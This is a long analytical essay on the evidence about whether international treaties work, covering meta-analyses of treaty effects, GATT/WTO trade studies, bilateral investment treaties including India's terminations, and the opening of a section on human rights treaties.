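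The two descriptions are compatible if Z was only an intermediate step. With groups of equal size, SMD is approximately 2Z/√N, where N is the number of independent observations. For the two studies above, this gives 2 × 1/20 and 2 × 4/80, which are both 0.1. Calculating Z first would make sense because most regression tables report the figures needed for it, while few report the group averages used in the SMD formula. This is the most likely reading, given the plan and the label on the chart, but the wording leaves other readings possible.

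Even if the team did pool Z-statistics, large datasets alone would not have produced the trade result. When a treaty has no effect and the studies are unbiased, Z averages zero however many rows there are. But a large dataset does magnify the effect of bias on Z. A spurious effect of 0.05 gives Z = 0.5 with the smaller study's standard error and Z = 2 with the larger study's.

### Larger effects at signature

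The review also compared estimates by whether the original studies measured change from signature, ratification or entry into force. Studies that measured from signature found the largest effects. Hoffman writes for Democracy Without Borders that studies of ratification found much smaller effects and studies of entry into force found none. This is odd if treaties work through law, because a treaty usually doesn't bind a state until it enters into force.

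Poirier and Hoffman suggest that treaties change governments through socialization, meaning that negotiating and signing a text makes its norms seem normal to the people involved. On this view, the legal steps that follow add little, so negotiation may be the best opportunity to influence governments.

The same pattern can arise when the law causes all of the change. Imagine a government that signs a treaty in 2000 and ratifies it in 2003, and that the treaty enters into force in 2006. An index of how well the government's policies match the treaty stands at 40 through 1999, rises to 50 in 2000, 58 in 2001 and 60 in 2002, and then stays at 60. Three researchers each compare the index's average over the three years before one of these events with its average over the three years starting in the year of the event.

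| Event | Average before | Average after | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature (2000) | 40 | 56 | +16 |
| Ratification (2003) | 56 | 60 | +4 |
| Entry into force (2006) | 60 | 60 | 0 |

These numbers reproduce the review's finding. They would be the same whether the negotiations had changed officials' minds or the government was preparing for a duty it expected to become binding. If the government was preparing for a binding duty, the reforms depend on the later legal steps, and a treaty that stopped at signature would achieve much less.

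States may also have a strategic reason to move early. *Before Ratification* argues that a state which expects to benefit from a treaty wants other states to ratify it too, so that it enters into force. By changing its own policies in advance, the state can make their ratification more likely. *Signaling by Signature* offers another explanation, tested on 126 environmental agreements. When many well-informed governments sign a treaty, they signal to domestic veto players, such as a legislature that must consent, that the issue is important. This may persuade the veto players to ratify, so the signature matters as a step towards the legal commitment rather than a substitute for it.

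Selection could also produce the pattern. If governments tend to sign treaties just as reforms they had already planned take effect, studies will find a large improvement around the date of signature even though the treaty did not cause it.

The comparison is also between different studies, and those that measured from signature may have covered different treaties and decades than those that measured from ratification. A better test would follow the same states through all the stages of one treaty. An even better one would examine treaties that governments signed but that unexpectedly never entered into force. Once it was clear that such a treaty would not take effect, most of the early changes should last if socialization explains them, but many should fade if governments were preparing for a legal duty.

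### Whether most treaties fail

The title of the 2022 paper states that international treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects, and Hoffman and colleagues write in its significance statement that the findings call into question the usefulness of more than 250,000 existing treaties. They studied 53, or about one in 4,700. A small sample can represent a large population, as in opinion polls, only if every member has a known chance of selection, and these treaties were not drawn at random. They were included because researchers found them interesting, their outcomes could be measured, and their evaluations contained enough detail.

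It is hard to say in which direction this distorts the result. Researchers may prefer famous treaties, which could be more ambitious than most and therefore easier to fall short of. Many other treaties are routine. An agreement between two countries on which airlines may fly between them almost certainly changes where planes land, and the effect is too obvious to need a long statistical study. The review had usable estimates for five environmental treaties, while *Signaling by Signature* alone covers 126 environmental agreements.

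The review also excluded treaties between only two countries, although its plan covered international law between "at least two states". This removed most investment treaties and the nuclear arms agreements between Washington and Moscow. It also means the averages include no treaties like an AI agreement between only the United States and China.

Poirier was more careful when he told YFile, York University's news site, that researchers have evaluated very few of the 250,000 treaties, so we do not know whether most of them work. He and Hoffman titled their summary *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, but they wrote in it that many treaties outside trade and finance "have either not worked or have been insufficiently studied with rigorous methods". The difference matters to a government deciding whether to negotiate a treaty, which should be discouraged if similar treaties have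 failed but only uncertain if nobody has studied them properly.

A statistically insignificant average for a field is good evidence that its treaties failed only if the confidence interval excludes even a small effect, defined in the plan as 0.2. With only five environmental treaties, the interval is unlikely to be narrow unless their effects are very similar.

The evidence may also be older than the publication date suggests. The search that Hoffman and colleagues describe in the plan ended in July 2014. Unless the team later extended it, the review leaves out eight years of research. The search may have missed some studies of trade and investment, because none of the ten databases in the plan specializes in economics, although several cover economics journals. The team did search for dissertations, which helps correct for journals' reluctance to publish statistically insignificant results.

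The finding has nevertheless spread with few of these qualifications. The citation database Scopus has recorded 80 citations of the review by Hoffman and colleagues. *Ethical and Practical Considerations for an Agreement to Ensure Equitable Vaccine Access*, a 2024 commentary, relies on the review's conclusions to question the value of a vaccine treaty without enforcement. But the review estimated only an average effect for other treaties, whose individual effects may vary widely.

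The evidence supports a narrower claim than the paper's title. Across many studies, membership in trade and finance treaties is associated with their intended outcomes, but the pooled evidence does not establish an average benefit in other fields. Economists have since applied meta-analysis to a more manageable question, how much membership in the World Trade Organization increases trade. These estimates concern the same treaty and the same outcome, but they still vary with the countries, statistical controls and trade data that researchers use.

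## Trade agreements and the exchange of market access

A tariff is a tax on imports. It protects domestic producers, and in a large country it can push down the price foreign exporters receive, so that foreigners pay part of the tax. A government may want to keep its own tariffs even if every country would be better off if they all dropped theirs. The invented numbers below show the yearly gains of two countries, with A's gain first.

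| | B sets low tariffs | B sets high tariffs |
|---|---|---|
| A sets low tariffs | 10, 10 | 4, 12 |
| A sets high tariffs | 12, 4 | 6, 6 |

Whatever B does, A gains 2 more by setting high tariffs than low ones. The same is true for B, so both set high tariffs and receive 6 each, when low tariffs would have given them 10 each. A trade agreement makes each country's access to the other's market depend on its own conduct. If A breaks the agreement, it gains 2 at first, but once B retaliates, A receives 6 instead of 10 while the retaliation lasts.

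*Institutions in International Relations* (Goldstein, Rivers and Tomz 2007) reviews this argument and two others about domestic politics. An agreement can help a government resist later pressure from companies that want protection. It also gives exporters a reason to oppose those companies. When steelmakers ask for a tariff, soybean farmers who expect to lose a foreign market in retaliation will lobby against it.

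Twenty-three countries signed the GATT in October 1947. They promised each other the tariff cuts they had negotiated, as well as "most-favored-nation" treatment, which means that a tariff cut for one member applies to all of them. Members negotiated further cuts in a series of rounds until the WTO took over in 1995. (Some newer trade agreements also attach conditions on labor, human rights or forests to market access.)

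### The gravity equation

To find out whether membership increases trade, economists usually start from the gravity model, in which trade between two countries grows with the size of their economies and shrinks with the distance between them. They add terms for membership:

log X(i,j,t) = γ1 × Both(i,j,t) + γ2 × One(i,j,t) + βZ(i,j,t) + ε(i,j,t)

X is the trade between countries i and j in year t. Both equals 1 if both countries are members, and One equals 1 if exactly one is. Z stands for the other controls, including income and distance, and ε is the error term. In this version, the comparison group is pairs in which neither country is a member.

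Economists expect γ1 to be positive, but the sign of γ2 is harder to predict. A new member may buy from other members what it used to buy from outsiders, which would make γ2 negative, but it may also lower its tariffs for everyone, which would make γ2 positive.

Because the dependent variable is the logarithm of trade, a coefficient of γ multiplies trade by exp(γ). A γ1 of 0.21 means trade is exp(0.21) − 1 = 23 percent higher when both countries are members. The percentage is close to the coefficient when the coefficient is small, but much higher when it is large. For example, a coefficient of 1.20 means 232 percent more trade.

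### Rose finds almost nothing

*Do We Really Know that the WTO Increases Trade?* (Rose 2003) was the first comprehensive test of the nearly universal assumption that the GATT had increased trade. Its answer to the title question was no. A shortened version appeared in the *American Economic Review* in 2004. Andrew Rose, an economist at Berkeley, used 234,597 observations of trade between pairs of countries from 1948 to 1999. He controlled for income, distance, common languages, land borders, colonial history and shared currencies, among other factors.

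In his main regression, γ1 was −0.04 and γ2 was −0.06, each with a standard error of 0.05. The 95 percent confidence interval for γ1 runs from about 13 percent less trade to 6 percent more, so chance alone is unlikely to have hidden a large effect. He did find large effects elsewhere in the same regression, including 136 percent more trade when a rich country gave a poorer one special tariff reductions under the Generalized System of Preferences, a program outside the ordinary exchange of concessions.

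In the raw data, by contrast, trade was flat or falling slightly in the five years before a country joined, then grew for at least five years. When Rose left distance and income out of the equation, pairs of members traded about three and a half times as much as pairs of outsiders. Most of that difference disappeared once he accounted for members' generally bigger and richer economies.

Rose reported 80 estimates of γ1, using different samples and methods. Their mean was 0.05, and 39 were negative. A few were much larger, including 0.59 for 1950 alone, 0.64 for 1955 alone, and 0.47 for trade among industrial countries, which is equivalent to 60 percent more trade. The early GATT may therefore have increased trade for its first members, even if the average effect over five decades was close to zero.

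Rose called his result an "interesting mystery" and suggested two explanations. The GATT had rarely forced developing countries to lower their trade barriers, and members often gave outsiders the same low tariffs they gave each other, although no rule required it. Other researchers later built on each explanation. A more basic challenge concerned which countries Rose had counted as members.

### Countries that took part without joining

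Rose took the dates of formal accession from the WTO's website. Tomz, Goldstein and Rivers argued that these dates miss many countries that had nearly all the rights and duties of members. They published this objection as a comment in the *American Economic Review* (2007) and developed it in their longer article using data from 1946 to 2004.

Founding members could bring their colonies into the GATT, and most did. When colonies became independent, they could keep applying the agreement without formally joining, sometimes for decades. Other countries took part provisionally while they negotiated their entry, as Japan did from 1953 until it joined in 1955. All three groups received most-favored-nation treatment and owed it in return. They generally could not vote, but this mattered little because the GATT seldom took formal votes.

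Formal membership also did not guarantee a country full rights with every other member, because Article XXXV let a member refuse to apply the agreement to a newcomer. Fourteen members did so when Japan joined, and the colonial powers among them also refused on behalf of their territories. Goldstein and colleagues count more than sixty countries that used this article or its successor in the WTO, limiting the rights of about thirty others.

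Both kinds of error make the treaty look weaker than it is. Suppose that taking part raises the logarithm of trade by 0.4, which means about 49 percent more trade, and that half of the pairs classified as outsiders were in fact taking part. The outsiders' average then includes half of the effect, so the regression will give a coefficient of 0.2, or 22 percent, even with perfect trade data. Counting members that had opted out as full members lowers the estimate further.

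With the corrected list, the GATT and WTO substantially increased trade, and the effect was about as large for colonies and newly independent countries as for formal members. This second result is useful because selection is less of a worry for colonies. Their governments had not weighed up the agreement and decided to join; the colonial power had decided for them. (It may still have chosen which territories to include. France left out Morocco, for example.)

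Rose published a reply in the same issue of the *American Economic Review*, and other economists continued to disagree. The new list had not fixed two statistical weaknesses in his equation, which ignored the barriers each country faces in trading with the rest of the world and dropped pairs of countries that did not trade at all, since zero has no logarithm. *The WTO Trade Effect* (Chang and Lee, 2007) used matching instead of the gravity regression and contradicted Rose. In 2011 Eicher and Henn, and separately Roy, again found no clear effect. A 2020 article by three Spanish economists was subtitled "After All, Rose Was Right".

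### Members with different obligations

Rose's first explanation, that the GATT required little of developing countries, implies that an average effect across all members is misleading. *The WTO promotes trade, strongly but unevenly* (Subramanian and Wei, 2003) therefore estimated separate effects for different kinds of members.

Industrial countries, which had negotiated most of the tariff cuts, imported much more as members. Developing countries generally did not, except for those that joined after the Uruguay Round, the last GATT negotiation, which ended in 1994. The effects also differed between sectors. Subramanian and Wei considered these differences consistent with the history and design of the GATT, under which obligations varied by country and product. The pattern also fits Rose's own estimate of 60 percent for industrial countries.

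This pattern is some of the better evidence that the agreement itself mattered. If countries had joined when their trade was about to grow anyway, there would be no obvious reason for the growth to follow the obligations so closely. It isn't proof, because late joiners may have been reforming their economies for other reasons. The size of the effect is also uncertain. The 2003 version of the study estimated that industrial countries' membership raised imports by about 44 percent of world trade, while Columbia Business School's description of the later version gives an increase in world imports of roughly 120 percent.

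### Adding what countries sell at home

Rose's second explanation was that outsiders often received the same low tariffs as members. Suppose a country buys goods worth 100 from GATT members, 100 from outsiders and 800 from its own producers. It then joins GATT and cuts its tariffs for everyone. It now buys 130 from members, 130 from outsiders and still 800 from its own producers. A researcher who has data only on international trade and compares imports from the two groups will find no effect, because both grew by 30 percent. But imports from both groups have grown relative to domestic sales.

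Mario Larch, Yoto Yotov and two co-authors made this comparison in *On the Effects of GATT/WTO Membership on Trade* (2019). They added each country's domestic sales to the trade data and found that membership had large positive effects on trade.

The equation that Larch and Yotov later used with three other economists also deals with Rose's two statistical problems. In simplified form:

X(i,j,t) = exp(β × WTO(i,j,t) + ψZ(i,j,t) + η(i,t) + θ(j,t) + ω(i,j)) + ε(i,j,t)

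WTO equals 1 when i and j are two different countries and both are members. Z stands for other trade policies that change over time, such as regional agreements. The equation explains trade itself instead of its logarithm, so pairs with no trade can stay in the data. The three remaining terms are fixed effects. The pair effect ω removes whatever is constant about two countries' relationship, such as distance or a shared language. The exporter-year effect η and the importer-year effect θ remove anything that changes a country's trade with all its partners in the same proportion, including its own economy. They also account for its access to other markets. (Australia and New Zealand trade a lot with each other partly because they are so far from everyone else.)

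These controls are stricter than those in most treaty research. Ordinary country and year effects cannot control for a change specific to one country in a particular year. But in trade data each country has many partners in the same year, so researchers can compare its trade with some of them to its trade with others.

Adding domestic sales weakens this protection. Suppose a new government opens its economy to imports for its own reasons and joins the WTO in the same year. Its imports from all countries grow relative to what it buys at home. The importer-year effect applies equally to imports and domestic purchases, so it cannot remove this change, and some of the growth will be counted as an effect of membership. Domestic data are necessary for measuring a tariff cut that applies to all trading partners, but they reintroduce selection bias when a country would have made the same cut without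 the treaty.

### The 2025 meta-analysis

In *Does the WTO Promote Trade?*, Campos, Larch and colleagues (2025) gathered the estimates from this dispute and added new ones. They searched Google Scholar in March 2022 for papers that cited Rose's article, and selected 71 papers with 2,547 estimates of the effect of GATT or WTO membership.

The coefficients ranged from −5.67, which would mean membership reduces trade by more than 99 percent, to 8.01, which would mean it multiplies trade about three thousand times. These extremes are useful mainly as a warning about badly specified regressions. The average coefficient was 0.21 when both countries were members, or 23 percent more trade (95 percent confidence interval 15 to 32 percent). When only one was a member, it was 0.13, or 14 percent more trade (5 to 23 percent).

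Campos and colleagues then used a meta-regression to estimate what a study following current best practice would find. For trade between two members, it gave a coefficient of 0.43, or about 54 percent more trade, which they round to 50. Whether a study included domestic trade mattered most, and leaving it out lowered the coefficient by 0.35. The six study characteristics and the standard error together explained only about 7 percent of the variation between estimates.

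Their new estimates use trade data from 1948 to 2019. The main specification gave 54 percent more trade between members. They regard this as an upper bound, because it may include general growth in international trade relative to domestic trade that the WTO did not cause. A second version removes that growth with a separate term for each year and gave 38 percent more trade. They call this a lower bound, because the WTO's tariff cuts caused some of the growth it removes.

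The range of 38 to 54 percent does not include statistical uncertainty. Allowing for correlated errors among observations that share an exporter, importer or year roughly doubled the standard errors, and the interval around the lower figure then ran from about 11 to 72 percent. The main estimates from other trade databases ranged from 19 percent for the lower version to 73 percent for the upper one.

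They also changed one part of the main specification at a time. The table shows the upper version's results for trade between two members.

| Specification | Coefficient | Change in trade |
|---|---|---|
| Main specification | 0.43 | +54% |
| Logarithm of trade, dropping zeros | 0.14 | +15% |
| Cruder controls for access to other markets | 0.39 | +48% |
| No pair fixed effects | 0.70 | +101% |
| No domestic trade | −0.05 | −5% |

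The whole estimated effect disappears when domestic trade is left out of the data. The same happened in all seven databases, where the coefficient was then never above 0.08. Rose's null result is therefore easy to reproduce, even with much better methods. Whether researchers find that the WTO increases trade by about half or hardly at all depends mostly on whether they compare international trade with domestic sales.

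That comparison has good theoretical grounds, since most-favored-nation tariffs and voluntary cuts for outsiders are hard to detect otherwise. But it is also the comparison most easily distorted by reforms that countries would have made anyway. The yearly terms in the lower-bound version remove only changes common to all countries, so they don't account for a particular government's plans.

The meta-regression and the new estimates both arrive at about 50 percent, but this is partly a coincidence, because they differ on how the choice of method affects the result. In the meta-regression, studies that used methods such as ordinary regression on logarithms found larger effects, and studies without pair fixed effects found slightly smaller ones. In the new estimates, both choices moved the result in the opposite direction. Only the role of domestic trade was clearly the same in both.

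#### Publication bias

If researchers don't publish unwelcome results, a meta-analysis will miss them. Small studies then need large estimates to reach statistical significance, so published estimates tend to grow with their standard errors. Campos and colleagues looked for this pattern and did not find it. For trade between two members, less precise estimates were if anything smaller, and the relationship was only weakly significant. They suggest that the dispute over the effect may have reduced selective publication, because after the first prominent study found no effect, both positive and null results were interesting enough to publish.

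The paper's claim that there is no evidence of publication bias is somewhat too strong, given the alternative methods in its appendix. One, a selection model by Andrews and Kasy, gives an average coefficient of 0.05, or 5 percent more trade. It estimates that significantly negative results were only about a third as likely to be reported as significantly positive ones, which could mean that researchers discarded results they found implausible. But the model assumes a particular distribution of true effects, and if membership really does almost never reduce trade, it may overestimate how many negative results were suppressed. A second method gives 0.08 with an interval from −0.78 to 1.00, which is too wide to be useful. A third gives 0.33 for trade between members, well above the simple average.

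Larch and Yotov, two of the meta-analysis's five authors, had also taken part in the dispute. *On the Heterogeneous Trade and Welfare Effects of GATT/WTO Membership* (2022), which they wrote with two other economists, also found a large average effect. The meta-analysis treats the methods they favor as best practice, so its adjusted estimate of 50 percent is not an independent check on their earlier results. This doesn't make the methods wrong, and many trade economists use them. The 23 percent average does not depend on this adjustment, but it includes many studies with known flaws.

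Campos and colleagues circulated versions of their paper in 2024 and 2025. The 2025 version had not been peer reviewed when it came out, and in May 2026 the economics index IDEAS still listed only working-paper versions.

#### Which trade grew

The new estimates show large increases in goods trade. The effects for agriculture and manufacturing were about two to three times as large as for services. Agricultural exports grew mainly from developing and emerging economies, while mining and energy exports grew mainly from advanced economies to the rest. Manufacturing exports grew in every direction.

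The breakdown by income is close to the opposite of what Subramanian and Wei found. In the main data, membership increased trade among developing and emerging economies, and between them and advanced economies, but had no clear effect on trade among advanced economies. Felbermayr, Larch and colleagues also found larger gains for poorer members, using data on manufacturing trade in 186 countries from 1980 to 2016.

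The studies cover different periods and make different comparisons, which may explain part of the contradiction. Many rich countries also joined the European Union and other regional agreements, and those agreements, rather than the WTO, may have increased their trade. The choice of database also matters. For trade among advanced economies, the upper-bound coefficients in Campos and colleagues range from −0.07 in one database to 0.59 in another. There is fairly strong evidence that the WTO's effects are uneven, but only weak evidence about which income group gains most.

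### Regional trade agreements

A regional agreement such as the North American Free Trade Agreement gives its members better access to each other's markets than outsiders get. In Rose's main regression, such agreements had a coefficient of 1.20, which means 232 percent more trade. But countries that already trade a lot are more likely to sign one, so much of that difference may have existed beforehand. Baier and Bergstrand (2007) addressed this with pair fixed effects, which compare each pair of countries with its own past, and still estimated that a free trade agreement roughly doubles trade between its members after ten years. Goldstein and colleagues also found substantial benefits from trade agreements other than the GATT and concluded that they complemented it. Later estimates vary even for a single agreement. *Everything You Always Wanted to Know About EU Membership Trade Effects* (Oberhofer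 and Wang, 2025) reports 586 estimates of how much European Union membership increases trade, all from one standard specification applied to twelve public data sources with different common restrictions on the data. Still, regional agreements give members an advantage that outsiders lack, so researchers can look for the effect without relying on domestic sales. This makes the case for them clearer than the case for the WTO.

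### Trade flows are not government behavior

All these studies measure trade, and private firms do most of it. Governments lower tariffs or drop quotas, and firms then look for foreign customers and suppliers on their own because it is profitable.

The evidence on government policy is less favorable. In a related study of trade policy, Rose found that almost no measure of trade openness was significantly correlated with GATT or WTO membership. Countries that liberalized usually did so many years after joining, and the GATT often admitted countries with closed economies that stayed closed for years. Trade policy is hard to measure, and a promise not to raise tariffs can encourage firms to export even if no tariff falls. Still, if membership hardly changed policy, some of the additional trade in the gravity studies probably has another cause.

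Even the larger estimates measure only how much trade grows when governments remove obstacles to something firms already want to do. A treaty limiting frontier AI development would require companies to give up something they expect to be profitable, so they would have an incentive to work against it.

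## Investment treaties and promises to foreign investors

Suppose a power plant costs 100 to build and would earn 130 over its lifetime, after running costs. A government that wants the plant promises a foreign company to take only 10 in tax, which leaves a profit of 20. But once the plant is built, the company could recover only 40 by dismantling it and selling the parts. The government can then raise the tax to almost 90, and the company will lose less by staying than by leaving. A company that foresees this won't build the plant, so it misses out on a profit of 20 and the government misses out on 10 in tax.

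Economists call this a time-inconsistency problem, because the promise that is best for the government before the investment is no longer best afterwards. A government may keep its word anyway to attract the next investor. Bellak (2015), in *Economic Impact of Investment Agreements*, doubts that this incentive is enough in many cases, since governments facing elections or short of money tend to give less weight to the long term.

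A bilateral investment treaty addresses the problem by letting the company sue the government before international arbitrators. If the company were certain to win back the extra tax, the government would gain nothing by raising it. But *Does Investor Protection Increase Foreign Direct Investment?* (Brada, Drabek and Iwasaki 2020) reports that a case can cost more than $5 million, that investors have at best an even chance of winning, and that arbitrators often award less than the company claims. Suppose the company loses 80 to the higher tax and has a one in two chance of an award of 60. The government still gains 50 on average by breaking its promise. The company can expect to get back only 70 of the 100 it would invest, before legal fees, so it still won't build.

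### What the treaties contain

West Germany and Pakistan signed the first bilateral investment treaty in 1959. There were 470 by 1990 and close to 2,000 by 2000, according to Hallward-Driemeier (2003), in *Do Bilateral Investment Treaties Attract Foreign Direct Investment?*, and states have now negotiated more than 3,000. (Hoffman and colleagues left two-state treaties out of their 2022 review, so the evidence on them comes from a separate literature.)

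A typical treaty defines what counts as an investment, sets standards for how the host state must treat it, and lets investors move their money out of the country. The host may expropriate an investment only for a public purpose, without discrimination, with due process and with compensation. Arbitrators have generally taken compensation to mean the investment's market value just before the expropriation became public. Many treaties apply the same conditions to measures "tantamount" to expropriation, which may include a regulation that destroys most of an investment's value even though the investor still owns it.

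Investment treaties are unusual in letting foreign companies sue the host government. Without a treaty, a company can go to the local courts, where the government may claim immunity, or ask its own government to intervene, which makes the dispute political. Under a treaty, the host government agrees in advance to arbitration, often at the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes, a World Bank affiliate. Each side usually picks one arbitrator, and the institution picks the third. There are few grounds for appeal, and the host's courts cannot change the award. In one case, the Czech Republic had to pay $350 million.

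The treaties give investors from both countries the same rights, but most of the investment flows from rich countries to poorer ones. Rich countries have signed few of these treaties with each other. Hallward-Driemeier suggests that they may see no need for them, or may not want to give foreign companies such rights at home.

### Contradictory studies

Researchers have mostly asked whether the treaties increase foreign direct investment, in which a company acquires a lasting stake in a business abroad. Hallward-Driemeier studied investment from the rich countries of the OECD to developing countries and found that hosts did not receive significantly more after they signed a treaty. Treaties covered half of this investment by 2000, but coverage had grown because more pairs of countries had signed them. Brazil was one of the largest recipients without having ratified any, while many African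 states had signed several and received little.

Tobin and Rose-Ackerman (2005), in *Foreign Direct Investment and the Business Environment in Developing Countries*, also found no benefit, and in some of their results treaties were associated with less investment. In the same year, Eric Neumayer and Laura Spess reported large increases in investment for developing countries that signed treaties, with a positive effect at every level of institutional quality. The legal scholar Jason Yackee then reran their analysis with several fairly small changes in method, and most of the effect lost its statistical significance.

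Later work did not settle the matter. Using data from 1985 to 2011, Lejour and Salfi estimated in *The Regional Impact of Bilateral Investment Treaties on Foreign Direct Investment* that a ratified treaty raises the stock of investment between two countries by 35 percent on average. Researchers also disagree about which host countries benefit. Hallward-Driemeier's results suggest that treaties help most where domestic institutions are already good, but Busse, Königer and Nunnenkamp (2010) argue in *FDI promotion through bilateral investment treaties* that treaties may substitute for weak domestic institutions.

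#### Total or bilateral investment

The findings differ partly because the studies make different comparisons, which can give opposite answers. Some studies relate the total investment a country receives to the number of treaties it has signed. Others look at pairs of countries, as in the gravity studies of trade.

Andrew Kerner argued in 2009 that an investment treaty can work in two ways. It protects the partner country's investors, and it also signals to everyone else that the government does not intend to expropriate, because the government gives something up by signing. For example, German and French companies might each invest 100 in a host country before it signs a treaty with Germany. If the signal raises both amounts to 110, total investment grows by 20, but a researcher who compares German with French investment will find no effect.

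Suppose instead that French companies set up German subsidiaries to get the treaty's protection and route 20 of their investment through them. German investment rises to 120 and French investment falls to 80. The comparison gives an effect of 40, although the host has received no extra investment. Lawyers call this treaty shopping, and it is common enough to distort the data. Singapore and Mauritius supplied more than half of the investment that India recorded between 2013 and 2019, much of it from companies based elsewhere.

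#### Measurement and reverse causation

Flows measure what investors add in a year, and stocks measure what they have accumulated. Stocks can change with asset prices when nobody has invested anything, while flows can be zero or negative, which causes trouble for researchers who use logarithms. Official figures also leave out what a foreign company borrows locally. (Egger and Merlo, among others, studied investors from a single country, Germany, partly because this avoids mixing national reporting standards.)

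Most studies also treat all treaties as equal, even though some give investors a much weaker right to arbitration. If investors care about that right, counting weak and strong treaties together will understate the effect of the strong ones. Yackee's *Bilateral investment treaties, credible commitment and the rule of international law* therefore examines whether formally strong legal protection attracts investors.

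Reverse causation would usually make treaties look more effective than they are. Governments often sign a treaty because they expect investment from the partner country, and that investment may arrive whether or not the treaty has any effect. Lejour and Salfi tried to correct for this with indicators of governance and membership of international organizations. But good governance also attracts investors directly, so it is hard to use it to isolate the treaty's effect.

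### The average effect

Bellak combined 309 estimates from 40 studies. He converted each into the percentage change in investment associated with a treaty. The averages ranged from 4 to 13 percent, depending on how the studies measured investment. After he corrected for publication bias, the effect on investment flows fell to 2.3 percent, which he called economically negligible.

Brada and colleagues used a larger sample of 2,107 estimates from 74 studies. To include studies with different units, they converted every result to a partial correlation:

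r = t / √(t² + df)

Here t is the estimate divided by its standard error. The degrees of freedom, df, are roughly the number of observations minus the number of estimated coefficients. An estimate with t = 2 and 10,000 degrees of freedom gives r = 0.02. The table shows the averages before and after correcting for publication bias.

| Type of agreement | Estimates | Simple average | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
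| Bilateral investment treaties | 1,290 | 0.047 | 0.016 to 0.017 |
| Multilateral investment treaties | 180 | 0.020 | 0.012 to 0.015 |
| Bilateral trade agreements | 358 | 0.023 | 0.019 |
| Regional trade agreements | 279 | 0.035 | 0.025 to 0.038 |

Brada and colleagues use a partial correlation of 0.07 as the threshold for a small effect, and about a quarter of partial correlations in economics are below it. By that standard, every figure in the table is negligible.

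A partial correlation is not a percentage, however, and a treaty can matter to a host country even if r is tiny. With a logarithmic measure of investment, and treaties unrelated to the other variables,

r ≈ d × √(p(1 − p)) / σ

where d is the treaty's effect on the logarithm of investment, p is the share of country pairs with a treaty, and σ is the standard deviation of whatever the model leaves unexplained. Suppose half of all pairs have a treaty and σ is 2, so that investment is often seven times higher or lower than the model predicts. An r of 0.017 then means about 7 percent more investment. Even the 35 percent that Lejour and Salfi found would give an r of only about 0.075. These values of p and σ are invented, but they show that "negligible" here partly reflects how much investment varies for other reasons. Bellak's 2.3 percent is easier to interpret, and it is small.

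Most of the underlying studies were also too imprecise to detect a small effect. Brada and colleagues calculate that the median estimate for bilateral investment treaties had a 14 percent chance of detecting an effect as large as the overall average. They acknowledge that the true effect may be positive. Their estimate of what a study following best practice would find is larger and reaches their threshold for a small effect.

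Studies of investment from rich countries, especially from the European Union, found larger effects. This makes sense, because a treaty between two countries that both import capital has little investment to protect. Whether a study used investment flows or stocks, signed or ratified treaties, or total or bilateral investment mattered less and made no consistent difference to its result.

The meta-analysis can do little to correct for reverse causation. Only about 4 percent of the estimates came from models designed to correct for it, too few to show how much it matters. If the other 96 percent are mostly biased upwards, the true average may be even closer to zero.

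### What happened when India ended its treaties

Withdrawal offers a better test when its timing is unrelated to investment. After losing a case to an Australian investor in 2011 and facing a growing number of claims, India decided to withdraw from its 87 investment treaties. It could not leave them all at once, because most had a minimum term, often ten years, and some then renewed automatically. India ended its treaty with Argentina in 2013 and 37 others in 2017, nearly always on the earliest date it could. Those dates depended on terms agreed years or decades earlier, so India is less likely to have dropped a treaty because investment from the partner country was already falling.

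*The Impact of Unilateral Bilateral Investment Treaties Terminations on FDI* (Hartmann and Spruk, 2020) compared investment from countries that lost their treaty with investment from the rest, and estimated that termination reduced investment by 14 to 28 percent. The published version put the estimated reduction at more than 30 percent. *The effects of India's bilateral investment treaties termination on foreign direct investment* (Kotyrlo and Kalachyhin, 2023) used difference-in-differences and synthetic control and also found a significant decrease.

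The details suggest that investors cared about legal protection. Investment fell after each treaty ended, not when India announced its plans, and investment from countries whose treaties stayed in force did not fall as India ended more of the others. This is evidence against the signaling explanation, at least for India. Investors whose home courts were as slow as India's hardly reacted, perhaps because they were used to such courts. The fall was mostly in mergers and buyouts, with no clear fall in new projects.

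But the 30 percent estimate probably overstates India's loss, because some investors appear to have rerouted their money through countries that still had treaties. When French investment is sent through Germany, for example, a comparison between countries counts it twice, as a loss from France and a gain from Germany. India's total inflows fell by about 9 percent in 2017, from $44 billion to $40 billion, and that drop also reflects every other influence on investment that year. India had also changed its tax agreements with Mauritius and Singapore, but leaving out those two countries did not change the main result.

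Public Citizen, an American advocacy group critical of investor arbitration, used official statistics for India, Indonesia, South Africa, Ecuador and Bolivia and reached a different conclusion. Investment from the former treaty partner rose after more than half of the terminations. Ending a treaty therefore need not cause investment to collapse, but the treaty may still have had an effect. If investment would have grown by 20 percent with the treaty but grew by only 5 percent without it, Public Citizen would count an increase, even though the termination reduced investment. We also can't infer much about Indonesia or South Africa from India's experience, since investors may worry more about India's notoriously slow courts.

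### Whether governments treat investors better

All of these studies measure what investors do, but the treaties regulate governments, and how one group behaves is not a reliable guide to how the other does. Investment could rise while a government kept breaking its promises, if investors relied on compensation as insurance. A government could also become more careful without attracting new investment, if the companies that wanted to come were already there.

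Counting arbitration cases does not solve the problem, because a state without treaties cannot face a claim under one, however badly it treats foreign companies. Investors filed fewer than ten cases a year until the late 1990s and about 50 a year from 2011, but claims also increase as more treaties come into force and more lawyers learn to use them. A better study would compare expropriations, sudden tax increases and broken contracts before and after a treaty, including those that never reached arbitration.

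A treaty may also change policy in ways its supporters did not intend. Hallward-Driemeier warns that governments may abandon reforms for fear of being sued. Tobin and Rose-Ackerman speculate that governments that make special deals with foreigners may neglect improvements that would help every business. Both effects are plausible but hard to measure, because a researcher would have to identify laws that a government would otherwise have passed.

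The evidence is clearer that being sued changes what governments do about the treaties themselves. Lauge Poulsen and Emma Aisbett found in 2013 that governments became much less likely to sign new investment treaties after an investor had brought a claim against them. India went further by leaving its treaties and drafting a new model treaty that gives investors fewer rights. By the end of 2018, none of its former treaty partners had ratified the new model. Governments evidently take the costs of arbitration seriously, but they can respond by leaving their treaties, so arbitration doesn't necessarily lead them to treat investors better.

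## Human rights treaties and domestic politics

A country that raises its tariffs can expect its trading partners to raise theirs. Torture is different. If Chile's police torture prisoners, Peru gains nothing by torturing its own, and the threat to do so wouldn't worry Chile's government. Foreign governments can protest or cut aid, but they bear the cost themselves, and the benefit goes to people who cannot vote for them. (Some trade agreements make market access depend on respect for human rights, which brings back a form of retaliation.)

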